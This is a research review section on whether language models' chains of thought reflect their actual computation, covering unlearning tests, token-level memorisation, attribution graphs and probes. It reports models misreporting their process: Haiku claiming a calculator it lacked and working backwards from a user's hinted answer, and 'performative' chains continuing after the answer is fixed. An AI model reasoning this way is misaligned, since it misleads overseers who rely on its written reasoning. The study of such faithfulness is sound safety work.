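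Wang and colleagues propose forgetting-augmented reinforcement learning (FARL), which follows each GRPO update with an unlearning update. The unlearning update makes the model less likely to produce the remembered answer straight from the question. They trained two models on mathematics and logic questions, then tested them with a cue and a planted answer that pointed to different wrong options.

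| Model and training | Followed cue | Followed planted answer | Accuracy, mathematics and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, original | 37.8% | 38.1% | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| with GRPO | 25.9% | 26.2% | 86.9% | 74.5% |
| with FARL | 19.7% | 23.4% | 89.1% | 75.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, original | 76.2% | 5.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| with GRPO | 35.6% | 23.1% | 93.2% | 71.2% |
| with FARL | 29.5% | 20.1% | 92.4% | 72.4% |

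Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and the unlearning added little. For R1-Llama-8B, GRPO reduced the effect of both interventions. This result is better evidence about training methods than the comparison between model families, because the starting model was the same.

R1-Qwen-7B followed the planted answer more often after either kind of training than before. The cue had much less effect after training, which may have let the planted answer influence the model more. Wang and colleagues state that FARL cut this model's overall rate of wrong answers from the interventions by 60.4%, but their table shows a fall from 82.1% to 49.6%, or about 40%.

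### Erasing a step from the weights

If a researcher deletes the line g = 9.8 from a chain, the model can recall the value again. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore remove the content of a step from the weights. Their test has four stages:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a chain and again without one. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree.
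2. They split the chain into sentences and train the model to make one of them less likely. The training changes only the part of each layer that earlier research identified as a store of facts. It targets nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, so that the model loses the content of the sentence but not the ability to write one.
3. They ask the altered model for an answer without a chain.
4. They return to the original model and repeat the process with the next sentence.

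The chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its sentences changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava later used this test on chains that did not mention a hint.

Tutek and colleagues tested four small models on four sets of questions. Between 22% and 71% of chains counted as faithful, depending on the combination of model and question set. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed more answers than putting a mistake into the text did. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school science questions, unlearning changed 44% of answers and mistakes in the text changed 18%. When only the text is wrong, a model can still draw on the correct fact in its weights.

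Putting a mistake into the chain tests whether the model uses the text in front of it, while unlearning tests whether the model uses the same knowledge when it answers without that text. The unlearning test requires the model to give the same answer with and without a chain, so it doesn't apply to problems that the model can solve only by writing out the steps. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, point out that it also covers only knowledge that the chain states. It would miss a remembered answer that never appears in the steps.

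### What unlearning may damage

Changing the weights can affect more than the intended sentence. Tutek and colleagues checked for this with a broad test of knowledge, on which accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. They also asked the altered models 20 other questions from the same set, and on average between 94.8% and 99.5% of these answers stayed the same.

Those percentages are for one unlearned sentence, but a chain has about eight sentences and needs only one changed answer to count as faithful. Suppose that accidental changes are independent of each other. The chance of at least one in a whole chain is then

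1 − (share of other answers unchanged)^(number of sentences).

| Model and questions | Other answers unchanged | Average sentences | Chance of an accidental change | Chains counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general yes-or-no questions | 95.7% | 8.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Phi-3, school science | 99.5% | 7.8 | 4% | 39% |

Side damage could therefore explain the whole result in the first row, but only a small part of the result in the second. The estimate for the first row is probably too high, because accidental changes may keep affecting the same few uncertain questions, and some of the other questions may need the fact that the model unlearned.

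A chain can also fail the test even though the model used its steps. A model that could reach 19.8 m/s by either of two calculations could still reach it after unlearning one. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of faithful chains as a lower bound. This assumes that the intended unlearning caused the changes in answers. They also report a correlation of about 0.93 between how thoroughly a model unlearned a step and how often its answer changed. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, but stronger unlearning also does more side damage, which could also change answers.

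People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly with the effect of unlearning that step. In a study of 100 examples, the correlation was 0.15. It rose to 0.27 when the researchers left out steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely.

### Familiar phrases and wrong tokens

Memorised patterns can also affect a single word or number in the middle of a chain. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The words "appearing 5" are common in the training data, so the model may have continued a familiar phrase instead of counting.

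Their method, STIM, takes the 20 most likely candidates for a token and ranks them once by the probability the model gives them and once by how often they occur in the training data with some part of the preceding text. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. STIM calculates three of these scores, each using a different part of the text.

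| Score | Part of the text | Score for "5" |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The words just before the token, as far back as the training data contains the same sequence | 0.81 |
| Mid-range | Five influential tokens from the model's own output | 0.24 |
| Long-range | Five influential tokens from the prompt | 0.03 |

A high long-range score means that the model favours tokens that often accompany the prompt's words in the training data, not that it copied the token from the prompt. The prompt triggers an association stored in the weights.

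Li and colleagues applied STIM to OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model whose training data researchers can search. Its tasks were solving word problems, calculating formulas, counting items and capitalising titles. Each task had an ordinary version and less common ones that used, for example, unusual numbers or binary arithmetic. The researchers used other models to find the first wrong step in each chain and the wrong tokens in that step.

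The local score was the highest of the three for 44–67% of wrong tokens, depending on the task and version. Li and colleagues conclude that local memorisation is the most frequent cause of these mistakes. But one score will be highest even when all three are low, and Li and colleagues don't report the same figure for correct tokens. If the local score is usually highest for correct tokens too, it doesn't explain the mistakes.

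The scores give some information about mistakes. In wrong steps, the highest-scoring token was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token chosen at random. Correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones on the ordinary versions of the tasks, but lower scores on the unusual versions. This may be because familiar patterns help the model with familiar questions but mislead it on unfamiliar ones.

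All of this evidence is correlational. Common continuations are often right, so a model that reasons well should favour many of them too. The formula v² = 2gh would probably score highly because textbooks repeat it, but that wouldn't make it a mistake or show that the model had memorised the rest of the solution. A more direct test would be to change "appearing" to a less common word and check whether the count changes.

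### Reasoning that helps a model recall a fact

In the cases so far, memory competed with the written reasoning or introduced errors into it, but writing a chain can also help a model remember. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three models whose reasoning users can switch on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Its two sets of 1,000 questions mostly asked for a single fact, such as the name of the tenth king of Nepal, so they required little reasoning.

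Gekhman and colleagues collected up to 100 answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k answers was right, using the faithful@k formula but counting right answers instead of mentions of the hint. Reasoning increased this chance for every model and both sets of questions. The increase was often larger with more attempts, and in some cases reasoning nearly doubled the chance. The researchers conclude that reasoning gives access to facts that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

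Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored much more often than it helps them infer facts they haven't. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–15% of the facts they hadn't stored.

These results undermine one simple way of separating knowledge from reasoning. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu treat a model's accuracy without a chain as its knowledge and any change with a chain as the contribution of reasoning. If a chain helps the model recall facts, part of any gain belongs to knowledge, and subtracting one accuracy from the other can't show how much. Across 15 models, a chain raised accuracy by an average of 19.0 percentage points in mathematics but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in politics.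 These losses don't contradict Gekhman and colleagues, because 14 of the 15 models had no special training in long reasoning. The exception, QwQ-32B, gained 4.1 points in history and 10.5 in law, though it lost 1.5 in politics.

### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that writing more tokens gives the model more computation, whatever the tokens mean. They replaced each chain of thought with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy in a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other.

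Writing the sentence only once helped less than repeating it, so the benefit didn't come just from switching reasoning on. More filler helped only up to a point, and on one set of questions performance declined after about 2,000 tokens. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots in an older chat model, so models may learn to use the extra computation when developers train them to reason.

No amount of filler matched real reasoning, which suggests that the content of the chain matters too. The second explanation, factual priming, is that writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall. To test this, the researchers used a language model to list the facts in each chain. They removed anything that repeated the question or linked an answer to it, then gave the list to Gemini with reasoning switched off. The list helped more than filler of a similar length.

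Gemini wrongly named Jitari Malla as Nepal's tenth king with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

It is hard to say how much each explanation contributes. In a later comparison, ordinary reasoning reached 27.9% and 56.9% accuracy on the two sets. If those figures are comparable with the earlier ones, filler alone produced at least about three-quarters of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to related facts, but they measure the gain over many attempts.

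Priming may also help explain why Tighidet and colleagues found that reasoning didn't remove the advantage of real articles over invented ones, since an invented name has no related facts for the model to recall. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap in accuracy was 3.1 percentage points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort, though this increase could be due to chance.

### False facts in the chain

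If related facts help a model recall the answer, false ones may mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in every chain, then compared chains with only correct facts to chains with at least one false fact.

| Questions | Right answers, all facts correct | Right answers, at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

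Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question. They plotted each question's accuracy in chains with false facts against its accuracy in chains without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and the researchers conclude that false facts lower accuracy even when the difficulty is the same.

A slope below 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the accuracies came from as few as ten chains, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even if false facts have no effect. The average difference in accuracy within questions would be a better measure. The most direct test would be to replace a true fact with a false one and let the model continue.

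Checking facts can still help choose between answers. In a simulation, selecting only chains that stated facts and got them all right raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set of questions and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second.

### Influence without an arrow

Priming complicates reasoning graphs because a line can make a later line more likely without logically supporting it. Suppose the falling-object chain begins, "Torricelli studied falling objects and fountains." Torricelli's name is associated with the formula for the speed of a falling object, so this sentence might raise the probability that the model writes v² = 2gh from 0.60 to 0.95. A reader would still draw no arrow between the two lines, because the formula doesn't follow from the sentence about Torricelli.

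Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, note that the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings out the memory, even if it isn't deductive or doesn't make sense to a person. Some cases are less clear than Torricelli's. A list of the first nine kings of Nepal doesn't imply the tenth, but anyone who knows that Birendra succeeded the ninth could use it to work out that he was the tenth, so a reader might reasonably draw an arrow from the list to the answer.

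A missing arrow of this kind doesn't make the chain seriously unfaithful, because the chain states the priming fact and doesn't misrepresent its role. But Liu and colleagues' unfaithfulness score would penalise it, because the score penalises any influence of earlier lines on a step without parents.

Lee and colleagues found that most wrong steps had no path to any proposed answer, but such steps could still affect the answer through priming. A false fact with no outgoing arrow could make a wrong answer easier to recall, and a monitor that checked only the steps on the path to the answer might miss that fact.

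Changing a fact can help separate priming facts from premises. If a researcher changes g from 9.8 to 9.5 and the model uses the new value as a premise, the answer should change to 19.5 m/s. Replacing Torricelli with another scientist might make the model less likely to produce the formula, but it doesn't imply any particular new formula or answer.

The effect of extra computation is harder to draw in a reasoning graph, because it comes from the length of the chain rather than any one step. Deleting a step removes both its content and the computation that came with it. Researchers could instead replace the step with filler of the same length, as Gekhman and colleagues did with whole chains. Any remaining difference would then be more likely to come from the content.

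## Tracing steps inside the network

Changing a reasoning step or a sentence in the prompt can show that it affects the answer, but not what the network does with it. Researchers study this with attribution graphs, which differ from reasoning graphs as follows.

| | Reasoning graph | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | A whole chain of thought | One token |
| Nodes | Steps in the text | Mostly internal features of the network |
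| Arrows | One step rests on another | One feature directly raises or lowers another |
| A recalled fact | A step with no arrow from earlier text | Usually a link between features |

### How an attribution graph is made

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information from one token to another, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes the information at each token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a map of neurons is hard to read. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) replaces the MLP with a transcoder, a wider block trained to give the same output with only a few of its units active at a time. A person can often name what one of these units, called features, responds to, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6.

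Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into the method that Anthropic uses. Their features read from one layer and can write to every later one, which shortens the paths in the graph. Training minimises

error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs + λ × penalty for active features,

where λ sets how strongly training favours having few active features. Their largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred are active at any one token.

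For a small 18-layer model, the substitute with transcoders chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. To make the outputs match exactly on each prompt they study, the researchers add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also keep the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run.

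With these values fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, its effect on that feature is 5 × 0.4 = 2. The effects of all incoming arrows add up to the total input of "say Austin", which becomes active if this total passes a threshold.

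Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. They add up each node's influence on the output along every path, using the same matrix sum that Walker and Ewetz apply to sentences, and remove the least influential nodes. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers name the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related features by hand.

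The graph is a hypothesis about the original network, because it describes the substitute. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. In many tests, they push features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a stronger intervention than removal. A large change in the output then confirms that the features matter, but the change is larger than their normal contribution.

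### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without writing a chain of thought. It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or identified the state first.

The attribution graph contains two routes to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital, and together these lead to "Austin". The other is a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which would have to exist if the model only used a memorised association. The researchers then changed features in the original model.

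| Change inside the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model writes something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model writes "Sacramento" |

The replacement is the best evidence for the two-step route. The researchers took the "California" features from a run whose prompt named Oakland instead of Dallas. The altered run still had "Dallas" in its prompt, so a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" alone would still have favoured "Austin".

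This case also distinguishes what comes from the prompt from what comes from memory. "Dallas" and "capital" are in the prompt, but nothing there places Dallas in Texas, so the model had to recall that from its own weights. The recalled fact is the link from the "Dallas" features to the "Texas" features. Walker and Ewetz's sentence graphs did not represent memory, but here it helps determine the arrows' weights.

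A reasoning graph of the same response would have one node, "Austin", with arrows from the prompt. Texas would be missing because the model never wrote it. If the model had first written "Dallas is in Texas", the reasoning graph would gain a step, but "Austin" might still depend partly on the direct link from "Dallas".

One written calculation can also involve several internal ones. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the sum 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the size of the result and another worked out its last digit. The two combined to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last one. In a reasoning graph, 95 would have arrows from 36 and 59, which would be correct even though the model didn't add the numbers the way schools teach.

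### A calculation that starts from the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three short chains of thought. In one, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph indicated that it really did use the square root of 64. In the other two, it had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly.

Without a hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They add that the model might have done some work that the graph didn't capture, such as favouring values near 1 or −1, which are the most common for a cosine.

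In the remaining case, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model wrote a value for the cosine and then multiplied it by 5. At the point where it wrote the cosine, the graph had links from the user's 4 and from the 5 to a feature for "4 ÷ 5 = 0.8". The model had worked backwards to find the value that would produce the user's answer. (In radians, the cosine is in fact about 0.755.)

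Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model's chain of thought consistently arrived at the new one. When they changed the suggested answer for the square root, the model still reached 8, though with some second-guessing.

A reader would draw an arrow from the cosine, 0.8, to the final 4. That arrow may be accurate, since the model could well have used the written 0.8 to produce the 4. But the reader would miss the arrow from the 4 in the user's hint to the 0.8. Deleting the hint could reveal this arrow, as in the example of the professor who thinks an object lands at 14 m/s, but the attribution graph also shows the operation that connects the two numbers.

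### What the graphs leave out

The published cases are ones where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They also had a clear guess about the cosine case before they began, whereas an auditor who didn't know what to look for would have a harder task.

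Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it records what information moved between tokens but not why, a gap that matters especially for tracing sources. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph links the first "Sally" to the second, but doesn't show that the model attended to the first because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. The graph for the cosine problem likewise doesn't show why the model attended to the user's answer.

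Error nodes hide other parts of the computation. In one example graph, made with a 10-million-feature transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to tokens in the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. For an unusual prompt, a malware request written in scrambled capitals, error nodes made up almost the whole graph at the scrambled words. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they can miss cases where a feature matters because another has switched it off.

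According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, other groups have replicated the method and reproduced many of the original findings, and free software now makes attribution graphs for open models with up to 4 billion parameters. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to comparing numbers, using a transcoder that reached 59% token accuracy. Naming and grouping features by hand is still slow. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automates part of this work, but its evidence comes from short factual prompts given to a model with 2 billion parameters.

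### Finding wrong steps from their attribution graphs

In 2026 researchers also began to use attribution graphs in large numbers. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a classifier called CRV that uses the computation behind a step to predict whether the step is wrong. CRV uses a separate attribution graph for each step, unlike CoT2Graph, described earlier, which uses one reasoning graph to judge a whole chain.

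The researchers replaced every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, made an attribution graph for each step and pruned it. They then reduced each graph to a list of numbers of three kinds:

- **Overall figures**, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token.
- **Figures for the nodes**, such as their average activation and influence, and how many are active in each layer.
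- **Figures for the arrangement**, such as the density of the arrows and whether a few nodes act as hubs.

A standard classifier made of many small decision trees learned to tell right steps from wrong ones. The table gives its AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong step than to a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Tested on | Best other method | CRV trained on logic | CRV trained on arithmetic | CRV trained on word problems | CRV trained on all three |
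|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 65.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 69.6% | 92.5% | 55.1% | 90.5% |
| School word problems | 62.6% | 44.4% | 57.0% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

CRV did best on every task when its training included that task. Probes that used the average activations of a step scored only 53–56%, so the graphs contained information that those probes missed. But CRV did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, with two scores below 50%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that mistakes in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns. A monitor would therefore need labelled mistakes from every kind of task it checks.

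When CRV's classifier is set to catch 95% of wrong steps, it also flags 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in word problems. Making the graphs takes a lot of compute, and Zhao and colleagues don't propose the method as a practical checker.

How strongly particular features were active seems to matter more than how the graph's arrows connected them. On arithmetic, leaving out the figures for the graph's arrangement lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out those for its nodes lowered it to 88.3%.

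In one case, the researchers used a graph to correct a model's mistake on the problem 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced it to a highly active feature associated with multiplying. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

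These two corrections show that the features affected the mistakes, but not that the patterns CRV detects cause mistakes in general. The first correction also relied on a person knowing that it was too early to multiply, since suppressing the same feature one step later would probably have done harm.

### Answers that form during the chain

An attribution graph covers only one moment. To follow an answer over time, researchers can apply a probe to each token. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using small sums such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the model how to write the chain in a fixed form. Here it restated both sums, gave the result "B = 5", restated the sum for A, substituted 5 for B to get "A = 1 + 5", and ended with "A = 6".

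The fixed form let them train a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable. They counted a value as available once a probe could read it with more than 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes read A correctly 18% of the time and B 51% of the time before the chain began, and both figures rose above 97% during the chain. In all nine models tested on this type of problem, neither value passed the threshold until the model was writing its chain.

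When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't need, the probes never read its value with more than 44% accuracy. The model apparently didn't work out the value, and the chain of thought didn't mention it.

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model relied on these values. They ran the model on a different problem, such as one in which B = 2 + 4 and the answer is 7, and copied some of its activations into the original run. If the original run then gave 7 instead of 6, the copied activations had influenced the answer. Copying activations from the chain of thought often changed the answer in this way, while copying those from the prompt had little effect.

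The places where changing the activations had an effect also matched the dependencies a reader would infer from the written steps. Changing the activations at "B = 2 + 3" in the chain changed the result "B = 5", and changing those at "B = 5" changed the 5 in "A = 1 + 5". This match is closer than the one Lee and colleagues found with masking, though the chains here were much simpler.

However, the test is biased towards the chain. The researchers kept the text of the chain fixed while they changed the activations, so the test did not measure any influence of the prompt that passed through earlier steps. The activations at "B = 5" also contain the written digit, so replacing them may have much the same effect as editing the text.

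### Answers that are ready before the chain states them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that often take several steps.

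The researchers stopped each chain at many points and tried to find the model's eventual answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model had to answer at once, without finishing its chain.
- A judge model read the text and stated which answer the chain had settled on, if any.

A probe that used only one token's activations performed close to chance, because relevant information can appear anywhere in a long chain. The successful probes learned to combine the activations of many tokens.

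On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, well before the judge could identify an answer in the text. On the science questions, all three began close to chance and improved together. The researchers compared how quickly the probe's and the judge's accuracy rose over the chain. A difference of zero means they rose at the same rate.

| Model | Recall questions | Science questions |
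|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative if the model keeps writing as if undecided after it has become confident of its answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the historical term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the start, but the chain went through all four options three times.

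In another example, about a line of Python code, the probe's leading answer was at first the output that an older version of Python would give. After the chain of thought mentioned the difference between versions, both the probe's answer and the written one changed. Reading the chain would therefore have given a fairly accurate picture of how the answer changed.

A gap between the probe and the judge doesn't always mean the chain of thought is misleading. The judge could label the text as undecided, so a chain that checks every option before choosing will produce a gap even if the checks are real. The rest of the chain might also correct the model in the minority of cases where the answer it favors early on is wrong.

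The researchers' study of second thoughts gives some support to this. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions, backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was highly confident throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. According to the abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, which is a stronger claim than a ratio of about two to one supports. These moments also did not reliably fall close to the shifts. In some combinations of model and question set they tended to come after a shift, and in others before one.

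The probe could also stop the model early. On recall questions, ending DeepSeek-R1's chains when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the harder science questions, a threshold of 80% saved half of the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy, so even there much of the text came after the answer was available.

### Why the results differ

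The type of task explains most of the difference. A model can recall what a historical term means in a single pass through its layers, but it can't solve a chain of unfamiliar sums that way. Kudo and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work by Cox. In that work, a probe could predict answers about sports before the chain of thought began, but it did poorly on a logic task that required several deductions.

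Model size probably matters too. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the recall questions and found that the probe could read the answer earlier in the chain in larger models. In the version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began close to chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Kudo and colleagues' largest model had 34 billion parameters, so a much larger one might solve their sums before writing anything. The Dallas case shows that even a small commercial model can combine two recalled facts without writing down the first.

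The two studies also used different probes, and nobody has yet run the same probe on both kinds of task in the same models to settle the question. Their results are still consistent enough to suggest a rule of thumb. If a model can answer a question without a chain of thought, the steps it writes are weaker evidence of how it reached the answer.

Decisions may form earlier than calculations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. The probe was often right before the model had written any tokens. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the task. When the decision changed, the model often gave reasons for the new decision in its chain of thought instead of arguing against it. The low end of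 that range suggests that an early leaning doesn't always determine the final decision.

Planning is a clearer case of a later word shaping earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed how the second line ended, while changing them at later tokens had no effect. They found such plans in about half of the poems they examined. A model that can choose a rhyme and write towards it could do the same with an answer, as it did with the cosine.

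### Signs of recall and reasoning

Some researchers have looked for an internal sign of whether a model is recalling or reasoning. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations of four families of models at the last token of each question. They subtracted one average from the other:

r = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions.

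The result, r, is a direction in activation space. The further a question's activations lie along it, the more they resemble those for reasoning questions. GPT-4o had rated how much reasoning each question needed, from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation between these ratings and position along r was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle. The direction separated reasoning questions from recall questions across subjects and languages, and Hong and colleagues report that adding r to the activations improved performance on reasoning tasks.

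This measures what kind of question the model has received, before it writes anything. The AttriWiki probes come closer to source attribution because they classify a single name. The falling-object problem would probably lie somewhere in the middle of r, but a researcher couldn't tell from that whether the model recalled g = 9.8 or copied it from the prompt. To find out, the researcher would need a measure that works at the token "9.8".

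Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), looked for features linked to chains of thought in two small models. They gave each model school word problems with and without three worked solutions in the prompt, then copied features from one run into the other. Features from the run with worked solutions made the right answer more likely in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but not in the one with 70 million. They conclude that chains of thought make reasoning more faithful in large enough models. However, they took the features from the end of the prompt, before the model had written a chain. The experiment shows that worked examples change how a model processes a question, but it doesn't show that the model uses the steps it then writes.

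### From one token to a whole chain

Internal tracing can reveal a step that the model never wrote, such as Texas, or an operation that contradicts the text, such as dividing 4 by 5. It could also help distinguish copying from recall when a fact is in both the prompt and memory. If the prompt gives g = 9.8 m/s² and the model has also memorized the value, an attribution graph for the token "9.8" might contain one path from the figure in the prompt and another from features for gravity. A researcher would then know which features to suppress to block copying or recall separately.

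Doing this for a whole chain is much harder. Bogdan and colleagues' chains averaged 144 sentences. At 20 tokens a sentence, that would be 2,880 tokens, and each would need its own attribution graph. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and people still have to name the features. Errors in the substitute network also grow from layer to layer, so long paths are less reliable than short ones.

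The links between steps are also where the method is weakest. When the model writes v ≈ 19.8 m/s, attention brings in the 392 from the line before. The method can record that the number came from that line, but not why the model used that line rather than another, which is often what a reasoning graph is meant to show.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) presents FlashTrace, a faster method for tracing influence between pieces of text. It scores a whole span of words at once and then follows the influence back through the chain to the prompt, which cuts the computation from hours to seconds. It also addresses a fault in older tools, which tend to assign influence to the model's intermediate steps and miss the parts of the prompt behind them. FlashTrace measures how important words are but doesn't identify the features that connect them. A researcher could use it to find that the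 user's 4 influenced the 0.8, then make an attribution graph for that one token to find the division by 5.

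## How training and model design change what the reasoning shows

Training and network design affect how closely a model's chain of thought matches the computation behind it. Some researchers have trained models to write reasoning that is easier to trace. Other training has led models to leave what they were doing out of their written reasoning, and stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

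### Computing the answer from a written graph

When a model writes both the steps and the answer, it can give an answer that doesn't depend on the steps. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the model write a graph that a program then runs. Each node is either a constant, which holds a number, or an operation, which names a calculation and the earlier nodes it uses. For the falling object, the model could write the first three columns of this table, and the program would work out the fourth.

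| Node | Type | Content | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| height | constant | 20 | 20 |
| g | constant | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| two | constant | 2 | 2 |
| half | constant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| product | operation | two × g | 19.6 |
| v_squared | operation | product × height | 392 |
| v | operation | v_squared to the power of half | 19.8 |

The value of the last node is the answer. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on example graphs, then trained them further with GRPO. For arithmetic problems, the reward has three parts:

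- A well-formed graph earns 2 points, and a malformed one loses 2.
- A right answer earns 3 points, an answer within 10% earns 1, and an answer within 20% earns 0.5. Worse answers lose points.
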